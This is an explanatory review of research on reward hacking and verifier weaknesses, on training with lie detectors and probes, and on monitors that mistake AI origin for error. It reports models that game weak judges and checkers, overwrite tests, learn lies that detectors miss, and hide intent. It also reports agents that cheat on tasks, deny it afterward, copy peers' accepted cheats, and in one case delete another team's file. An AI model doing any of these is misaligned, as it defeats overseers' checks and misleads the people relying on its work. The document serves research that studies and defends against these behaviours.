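With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off, and an increasing share of the apparent progress came from exploiting the judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also had this problem when trained with the weak judge.

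The misses fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a criterion when an answer met only part of it, implied the required point without stating it, or mentioned a related topic. A rubric might ask for a drug's name and its maximum dose, and the judge might give credit for the name alone. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. The model could earn credit with answers that almost met the criteria, without any exotic trick.

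A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge, but judges comparing whole answers without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The same happened with factuality rewards that counted true claims. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may reward completeness in the same way, and the strong judge's gains there don't prove that the answers were better overall.

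Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. This is consistent with the proof about training logs, because the method also uses the rubric and the model's understanding of it. The method can't detect problems that the rubric omits, and it has been right in only four runs.

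Developers can train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other tricks that worked on the retrained judges 8.75–31% of the time, much as a retrained AI-text detector can be vulnerable to a new attack. Judges may also get worse as models improve. One judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, probably because strong models' mistakes are more plausible.

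### Training with a known true score

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is only a better judge, and it could share some of the weak judge's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true score a program can calculate. The model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision.

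The true score is an F1 that combines the share of cited features that mattered with the share of deciding features that the explanation cited. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this score and on several flawed versions of it. The "selection error" in the table, which they measured before any training, is the chance that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The true score started at 0.731.

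| What the reward checked | Selection error | Final score on that check | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation included the deciding features | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision was right | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model padded its explanations. Suppose three features decided a request and the model cites those three plus five others. The eight features together are enough to settle the decision, so the flawed reward is perfect. But only three of them mattered, so precision is 0.375 and the true score is about 0.55. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a word limit would not have caught the padding.

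The last row shows that a verifier can also fail without being hacked, if it is too easy to satisfy honestly. The model almost always stated the right decision, so the answers within nearly every group got identical rewards, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score barely changed.

Some verifier flaws did no harm. A verifier that couldn't distinguish between closely related features still produced true scores of 0.844 and 0.806, and an AI judge did about as well as the exact score. These verifiers scored explanations inaccurately but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends only on comparisons within a group.

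Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The verifier in the third row had a lower selection error than the one in the second but was still hacked, because it was optimistic, meaning that it scored explanations above their true value, and because the model could easily pad its explanations. In ten repetitions with different models and software, the reward in the second row always led to a lower true score than the exact reward, by a clear margin in seven. The size of the loss varied too much to predict, so testing a verifier before training can give a developer a fair idea of what will go wrong, but not how badly.

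### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies that every step follows from the rules. Even a strange or badly written proof establishes the formal statement if the kernel accepts it. A model can't use confident wording to get an invalid step past the kernel, as it might with an AI judge.

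But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. The claim that every whole number whose square is 2 is prime has a valid proof, because there is no such number. Someone who meant to write a different claim would have a correct proof of a useless theorem. A formula that looks right on paper can also mean something different in a proof checker because of the checker's conventions. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

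Such mistakes are common in the collections of formal problems that researchers use to train and test models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five such collections that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proved. Some statements were empty in this way, which makes a model look better than it is. Others were impossible to prove, which makes it look worse, and some of the surrounding software had loopholes.

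It therefore matters who writes the theorem statement. If a person wrote and checked it beforehand, the model can pass only by finding a valid proof, which is what the developer wanted. If the model translates the problem into a formal statement itself, changing the theorem may be easier than proving it. A person can remove most of this risk with little effort by checking only the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

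Automatic translation can still be good enough for training. One system took a model's most common answer to a math problem, translated it into Lean and accepted it only if a proof succeeded. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but training with this system gave an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, close to the 35.56 from training with the answer key. The model apparently couldn't learn to exploit the translation errors.

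Exact checking doesn't prevent hacking if the program checks the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues asked models to find the rule behind a set of labeled examples, and a program checked whether the proposed rule gave the right labels. Many trained models listed the label of each example instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker, which required the rule to still work after the problem's superficial details were changed, removed the advantage of listing labels.

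### How often deployed agents cheat

These experiments mostly used small models and deliberately weak verifiers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for more of the 20 models.

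| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table don't mean much, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 1% and 50% is real. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. It counts more than fooling a verifier as cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

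Cheating rates from different tests can't be compared directly, because they depend on how tempting the shortcuts are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which used an earlier set of tasks with natural shortcuts, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Making the graders harder to exploit cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks that agents completed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that, on a different test, the evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts.

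Pass rates can hide this. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. MIRI reports that the auditor judged 63% of the successful solutions to have come from retrieving a known fix rather than working one out. The code may have been good, in which case a defect monitor should pass it. But the benchmark was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem, so the origin of the solution matters.

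Measured cheating rates also depend on the monitor, which can miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for forbidden actions in its cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. All five models it tested cheated at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterward, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking what it did.

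Agents that work in teams may cheat more than tests of single agents suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents built on six leading models could see each other's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

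Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A verifier that catches a cheat keeps it from earning a reward, but other agents can still learn it if the rejected work stays in the shared record.

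## Training with a lie detector

Most verifiers judge only a model's output, but a lie detector can also use the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a text. Cundy and Gleave used such a detector to help train models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They then counted how often the models told the truth, lied and got caught, or lied without getting caught. More truthful answers would mean that training had corrected the dishonesty, while more undetected lies would mean that the models had learned to evade the detector.

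### The experiment

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a glitch, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions a 12% rise in app usage.

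The detector was a simple classifier that estimated the probability of a lie from activity in the middle layer of the original model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples. They could set its threshold to catch anywhere from about 35% to over 99% of lies, but catching over 99% meant also flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

They then simulated people who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector warns them. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labelers chose between two answers with probabilities proportional to e^score, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.)

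The researchers trained models on these preferences in two ways. In the online method, GRPO, a reward model learned to predict the preferences and then scored new answers from the model being trained. The offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), used only the fixed pairs. Most runs used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and some used versions with 1 and 3 billion. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were lies. Its judgments matched human ones 91% of the time.

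The detector always read the original model's activity, even when it scored a trained model's answers. A trained model could therefore get past it only by changing what it wrote.

### When lying pays

Leave aside false alarms and the KL penalty for now. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie scores −1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its average score is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

Telling the truth scores 1, so lying scores higher on average only if the detection rate, p, is below one third. At a detection rate of 90%, the average lie scores −0.7.

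The formula also shows why a developer might want a detector. In one of Cundy and Gleave's scenarios, a developer can afford expert checks on 18,000 of 120,000 responses. Random checks would catch 15% of lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55. If the developer instead used the experts to train a detector and review the responses it flagged, the developer would catch 80% of lies, and the average reward for lying would be −0.4.

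But p is an average over the lies in the dataset, and training can change which lies a model tells. Suppose nine in ten lies are of a common kind that the detector catches 97% of the time, and the rest are of a rarer kind that it catches 27% of the time. The overall detection rate is 90%. The common kind scores −0.91 on average, but the rarer kind scores 1.19, more than the truth, which makes it an exploitable miss. RL can reinforce the rarer kind until it replaces the common one, and the overall detection rate then falls to 27%.

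In the experiment, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so a lie should have earned an average reward of only 0.29. Online training still produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold.

### Which models became honest

The table shows three of the trained models alongside the original one. Each trained model answered 100 questions.

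| Training | Lies the detector caught before training | Answers that were lies afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Online (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Online (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| Offline (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

The last two models lied less than the original, so training seems to have removed some of its dishonesty. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that online training led to lies in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, but in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. Offline training kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, though it reached 65% with a much less sensitive detector.

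Cundy and Gleave suggest that the offline method did better because it gives the model less opportunity to explore. In online training, the model gets a score for each of several answers to the same question, so it can learn which wordings score well. In offline training, it learns from only one fixed pair of answers per question.

A stronger KL penalty also reduced deception in online training, from 95% to as little as 25% with a detector that caught about 68% of lies. When the penalty was very weak, the undetected lies became repetitive and formulaic.

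Many of the undetected lies from the 57% run still scored well above truthful answers. A lower detection threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

### Why accurate detectors did better than expected

Suppose a model starts out lying in 20% of its answers. The table uses the KL penalty formula to show how often it would lie at the ideal end point of training.

| Detection rate before training | Stronger penalty (β = 0.5) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.25) |
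|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 85% |
| 90% | 16% | 58% |
| 99% | 2% | 12% |

Both a better detector and a stronger penalty reduce lying. But most of Cundy and Gleave's runs used a weaker penalty than either one in the table. At that penalty, the formula predicts that nearly all answers would be lies in all three rows, yet the model trained with the 95% detector lied in only 8% of its answers.

The reward model probably explains part of the difference. It had to learn from the preferences which lies the detector missed, and a very good detector left few examples. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact scores instead, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before the trained models became mostly honest, up from about 60%. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because as detection improved, the reward model got worse at recognizing undetected lies only gradually, while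 the deception rate dropped sharply.

If honesty depends on the reward model failing to learn the detector's weaknesses, better reward models could make the method less safe. But larger models also tend to yield better detectors, so it wasn't clear which effect would be stronger.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using online training on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty so that models of every size moved about equally far from their starting points. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. At lower detection rates, the larger reward models learned to favor undetected lies more strongly, but the larger models also lied less before RL began, which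 offset this effect.

A rate of 14% is still high for a detector that caught 99% of lies at the start. Some of those lies might not have escaped the training detector, because the researchers measured evasion with a fixed threshold that is harder to trigger. They also ran the largest model only once per setting.

### Keeping the detector useful

A detector also has to be trained on the same kind of data as the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a 90% detection rate, such a detector flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. If experts have to review every flag, these higher rates remove most of the savings.

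A cheaper version of the method, which skips the experts and treats every flagged answer as a lie, worked about as well in these tests, even with false-alarm rates up to roughly 50%. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test of the same idea, deception rose again when the detector was set to catch nearly all lies, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector. That result depends heavily on one run.

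In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether a monitor's accuracy before training predicts its success. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalized it whenever a monitor flagged cheating. Some monitors were real, while others were simulated by taking the correct labels and flipping a fixed share at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training.

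Comparing average rewards works when a monitor's errors are random. In the 90% simulation, cheating would get an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt about 1.25. The real monitors' errors followed patterns, which the model learned to exploit during training. After the model learned to get past one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy when used in training.

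The model also learned to cheat less often when problems were easier to solve honestly. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this payoff changes during training. In one of its tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, even if the program has a bug. Reporting a bug earns r, but only if the model gives an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability s, reporting the bug has the higher expected payoff when sr is greater than b.

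They compared this kind of reward with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. On a similar logic task, they set sr at 95% of b, so that bluffing earned slightly more at the start. All four models trained with the real checker first became less honest, then recovered and gave the honest verdict on 68–85% of the relevant problems. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing almost every time. With the checker, practice raised s until honesty earned more than bluffing, but the lottery did not reward improvement. Lie-detector training can instead make bluffing more rewarding, because practice may lower p.

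Paying more for honesty has a limit. When sr was three times b, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

Another option is to update the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model being trained. Unlike Cundy and Gleave's, this method adjusts the model's weights directly to lower the probes' scores, so the model could in principle evade the probes by changing that activity. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, honesty under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes still separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98–0.99.

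These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same 100 test prompts. They compared updated probes with fixed ones only in a separate experiment on harmful requests. In that experiment, models trained against fixed probes passed the probes but kept much of their harmful behavior.

Training against a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk, since penalizing it can lead the model to hide its intent.

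### What counts as a lie

Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the facts in the prompt. This makes lies easy to label, but a monitor could also find them by comparing the answer with the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that monitors reading the text would outperform their detector on this dataset. Reading a model's internal activity would be more useful for lies that the text doesn't reveal, which neither study tested.

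Such lies are harder to label. A model playing a company spokesperson, for example, may be acting a part rather than lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then looked for answers given under pressure that contradicted those beliefs. A review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels. Detectors trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies in their training data, but only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds.

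*Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But it cautions that these results may not carry over to lies that a model has learned through training, the kind that matter here.

The KL penalty also relies on the model being honest at the start. Cundy and Gleave used chat models whose developers had already trained them to be honest, so staying close to the original model usually meant telling the truth. In the calculation above, a 90% detector and the stronger penalty resulted in lies in 16% of answers. With the same settings, a model that started out lying in 80% of its answers would still lie in 75% of them.

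The simulated labelers followed one fixed rule, based only on whether an answer was a lie and whether the detector had caught it. Real people also judge whether an answer is useful, and they don't always prefer a lie they fail to notice. The dataset has no measure of usefulness, so the experiment can't show whether the honest models gave useful answers.

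## Monitors that confuse origin with error

A monitor trained to find falsehoods learns whatever separates the false examples from the true ones in its training data. If an AI wrote many of the false examples and none of the true ones, the monitor can do well just by recognizing AI text. A monitor that does this mostly detects AI origin, though its owner believes it detects errors.

### Fake-news classifiers

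Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, tested ten classifiers that judge an article by its wording alone. Half of the training articles were true and written by people. The other half were false, with equal numbers written by people and by ChatGPT. The researchers also tested the classifiers on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows how one classifier, RoBERTa-large, did on celebrity news.

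| Article | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Human, true | 80.9% |
| Human, false | 78.0% |
| AI, false | 99.9% |
| AI paraphrase of a true article | 24.2% |

Without the paraphrases, a classifier could score 75% by flagging all AI text and passing all human text, whatever it said, and would be wrong only about the human falsehoods. The ten real classifiers scored 82–88%, so they had learned somewhat more than this shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for AI paraphrases of true articles. RoBERTa-large did worst on these, and the other nine got 31–58% of them right.

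Some of the rejected paraphrases may have contained errors. Su and colleagues compared them with the originals by embedding similarity and had two of the authors rate their readability and style. Neither method reliably catches a changed date. But ChatGPT is unlikely to have made three-quarters of the articles false.

The researchers tried two ways to remove the shortcut. For a simpler classifier, they dropped the stylistic features that distinguished AI falsehoods from human ones. The classifier then caught more human falsehoods (53.9%, up from 47.3%), but caught fewer AI falsehoods and wrongly flagged more true human articles. The researchers propose adding AI-paraphrased true articles to the training data, so that AI style no longer predicts falsehood. With this change, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 90.7% of the AI-paraphrased true articles and caught 84.5% of human falsehoods, up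 from 78.0%.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) found that detectors can also learn the opposite shortcut, treating AI-written articles as true. When ChatGPT had written all the true training articles and people all the false ones, RoBERTa-large caught only 4.4% of AI-written falsehoods. Replacing a third of the false training articles with AI-written ones raised that to 98.0%.

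Training only on human articles gave the most balanced results, because the classifier could not learn to use an article's origin as a clue to whether it was true. It did almost as well on AI articles as on human ones, although its training data contained no AI articles. Su and colleagues recommend this approach when nobody knows how much AI text the classifier will be used on.

Later work doesn't show a consistent bias against AI text. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three models paraphrase both true and false items and tested 17 classifiers. On COVID-19 news, the classifiers did slightly worse on the paraphrases. For instance, the F1 of a BERT-based classifier fell from 0.93 to between 0.88 and 0.92. On politicians' statements, the classifiers did poorly throughout and showed no consistent difference. Das and Dodge conclude that AI-paraphrased fake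 news is harder to detect, but their scores combine true and false items, so wrongly flagged true items could explain part of the drop.

Removing the origin shortcut also leaves other shortcuts in place. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests misinformation detectors on several of these, including sentiment and topic. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets. The rewriting lowered the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. This is evasion, since the claims were as false as before, and a classifier that judges truth by wording will always be vulnerable to it.

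### Asking people about source and truth separately

Studies of human readers often ask only whether an article is real or fake. A reader who answers "fake" might mean that the story is untrue or that a machine wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) instead gave participants two sliders, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on short news items written by people or by one of six AI models.

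AI and human texts got nearly the same average scores on both sliders. Participants couldn't tell AI texts from human ones and, unlike the 2023 classifiers, didn't rate AI texts as less truthful.

This evidence is weaker than one would expect from 2,318 judgments, because about 98% of the texts came from an AI. If the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human texts, and a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation could have gone undetected. The paper also states that everyone rated at least five texts, which can't be right if 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments. The newest of the six models was GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show how people respond to text from current models.

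Some participants may still have mixed up the two questions. Loth and colleagues found one group that gave low scores on both sliders and another that gave high scores on both. After about 30 texts, participants increasingly defaulted to "fake". General suspicion would explain both patterns, but the paper doesn't report how closely each person's two ratings of the same text agreed.

### Judges that prefer AI text

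Quality monitors often have the opposite bias, in favor of AI text. Developers train chatbots to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, so chatbot text can score higher than human text.

Lee, Tack and Shin used this to build *ReMoDetect* (2024), an AI-text detector. They found that an ordinary reward model, with no training in detection, distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Across a mix of stories, news and biomedical text, its average AUROC fell to 0.79, and it caught only 17% of AI texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. They then trained it to score AI text even higher, and to score human text that an AI had partly reworded between human and AI text. This raised the AUROC to 0.98 and the catch rate to 77%.

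A company that trains a chatbot to score highly on reward models may therefore be making its text easier to detect. Someone trying to evade ReMoDetect would have to write text that its reward model scores lower. Lee and colleagues suggest training language models with ReMoDetect to make the models' writing more human-like. That would optimize the models against a provenance monitor, and since this monitor began as a measure of quality, the text might get worse.

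AI judges may score AI text highly because they are biased or because the text is better, so their preferences have to be compared with those of human readers. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people who had experience writing papers about AI compared anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. AI drafts won 208 of 904 decisive matches against human ones (23%). The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

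*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 AI stories. Human readers saw little difference and slightly favored the AI stories on two of 11 qualities. An AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them.

The smallest comparison comes from *On Slop*, a 2026 essay by the blogger janhkirchner, who drafts posts with AI. The blogger had a model write five versions of a paragraph and an AI judge pick the best, which was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human text with AI rewrites, the blogger preferred the human text 90% of the time, and the AI judge preferred it 5% of the time. The test used one person's taste as the standard.

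| What they compared | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Elo ratings of human literature reviews and GPT-5.2's | 1,669 and 1,449 | 310 and 2,490 |
| Creativity of human and AI stories, out of 5 | 3.16 and 3.27 | 4.90 and 5.00 |
| How often the human paragraph won | 90% | 5% |

The people in these three tests disagreed about whether human or AI text was better, which is unsurprising given how different the texts were. But in every test, the AI judge favored AI text more than the people did. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers also prefer AI-written research papers.

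The judges in the table didn't need to be told who wrote what, so they were probably reacting to style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, though there were only two human readers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that GPT-4o roughly agreed with human examiners about the style of AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam but missed many legal and logical errors, even when it was given the correct analysis.

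In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI judges gave the same text different scores when only the author label changed, sometimes in favor of a rival company's model and sometimes against it.

Adding a second AI judge may not help. In the literature review test, Qwen3 agreed with another AI judge about overall usefulness 75% of the time but with the experts only 61% of the time. The judge did better when it was shown similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. However, human drafts usually won in this dataset, so the judge may partly have learned to recognize human writing and treat it as a sign of quality.

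### What "slop" measures

The definition of "slop" can lead people to confuse origin with error because it includes both. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Oxford definition, which describes slop as material from a language model that people often view as "low-quality or inaccurate". A monitor for slop in this sense would have to check both a text's origin and its quality.

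Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts what makes a text slop and sorted their answers into seven kinds of fault: irrelevance, low information density, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Human writing can have any of these faults. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles written by people and by AI models, and AI answers to search queries. They judged whether each text was slop and marked the faulty passages.

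The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. A measure better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor. The editors agreed much more on where the problems were, and 64–80% of the passages they marked overlapped. The more faults they marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop, but which faults mattered depended on the type of text. Factual errors and poor structure mattered most in short answers, while tone and irrelevance were among the faults that mattered in news.

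AI models were no better at applying the label. GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop, and it found only 12% of the texts the editors had labeled. The best of the simpler methods used only sentence structure and had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. A model could evade a monitor like that by rearranging sentences without adding any information.

*On Slop* proposes separating two meanings of "slop": bad thinking, which people were producing long before chatbots, and the recognizable style of AI writing. The author built a separate grader for each. A program counts stylistic tells from a fixed list, and a panel of AI critics looks for faults in the thinking, with each critic responsible for one kind. A model rewrites the sentences that the critics flag, and the program rejects any rewrite that adds tells.

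After six rounds, the number of tells was usually close to zero, but the critics still found faults, though few serious ones. Keeping the two scores separate made this visible, since a single score could have improved just as much from removing tells alone. In a blind test on 40 paragraphs, the author liked the results about as often as the human originals. But in a sample that small, a real preference of 60% for the human text could easily look like a tie, and the author recognized some of the originals.

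Separate scores also let an editor reject a draft that lacks substance without accusing its writer of using AI, as *Slop detection, not AI detection* (2026) points out.

### When origin is a reasonable guide to quality

Using AI origin as a sign of error makes sense while AI text is worse on average and nobody is hiding where it came from. *On Slop* argues that readers are rational to skip text in the AI style, because that style and careless thinking tend to go together. An editor who can check only some submissions could reasonably start with those that look AI-written.

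Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts, half of them written by an AI, and 40% of the AI texts and 10% of the human ones contain a serious error. A monitor flags every text that looks AI-written. The table shows what happens when writers start disguising AI text without correcting its errors.

| Which AI texts writers disguise | Flagged texts with an error | Share of all faulty texts caught | Unflagged texts with an error |
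|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| A random half | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Only the faulty ones | 0% | 0% | 36% |

In the second row, flags are as reliable as before, so an editor who checks only flagged texts wouldn't notice any change. The third row is an extreme case, but people with something to hide will plausibly work harder to disguise their use of AI than people who used it carefully and see no reason to conceal it. In that case, looking human could become a sign of lower quality.

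The correlation between AI origin and error can also disappear without anyone disguising AI text. If AI models improved until only 10% of their texts contained an error, flagging a text as AI-written would not indicate its quality.

Judges that prefer AI text create the opposite pressure. Using a judge's scores to pick the best of several drafts, or to train a model, favors whatever the judge scores highly. If that is partly AI style, the text will take on more of that style whether or not the content improves. Tutone and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI judges help train the next models, which then write even more in the style the judges prefer. Human writers competing for high scores from the same judge would have a reason to imitate that style, while a monitor like the 2023 fake-news classifiers would give them a reason to avoid it.

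An editor can still use origin to decide which texts to check first, as long as the check is for errors. A random sample of the unflagged texts would also be worth checking, because their error rate rises in both rows where writers disguise AI text.

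## How journals, Wikipedia and software projects screen AI submissions

Journals, conferences, Wikipedia and software projects receive AI-written submissions, and each has had to decide whether to look for AI use or for errors. Several published their rules in 2025 and 2026, and some published results.

Accusing people based on a detector alone is risky even if the detector is good. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, 10% of them written by AI, and a detector flags 90% of the AI papers and 1% of the human ones. It flags 900 AI papers and 90 human ones, so a person wrote one in eleven of the flagged papers.

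An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between writers. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of papers by nine-tenths of the human authors, and 9.1% of papers by the other tenth, who write more like an AI. The average is still 1%, but about 82 of the 90 wrongly flagged authors come from the smaller group. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), if some students' writing overlaps with AI text, any detector that sees only a single text must trade false accusations against misses.

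### References that don't exist

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced that it would suspend every listed author for a year if a submission clearly contained AI output that nobody had checked. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, evidence includes references to nonexistent papers and remarks left behind by a chatbot, such as an offer to revise a summary.

Moderators can prove that a reference is fabricated without settling who wrote the text. They can check whether the cited article appears in the journal at the volume and page given, and a made-up reference is just as bad whether it came from a person or an AI. They do have to allow for honest mistakes such as a wrong year, and failing to find an obscure book doesn't prove that it never existed. But a citation to a nonexistent article in a well-indexed journal is much better grounds for a penalty than a detector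 score.

arXiv's rule is partly about origin, too. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". A leftover chatbot remark is evidence of AI use rather than a false claim. In both cases, though, an author who had checked the paper properly would have fixed the problem, and the rule doesn't penalize authors who use AI and check the result.

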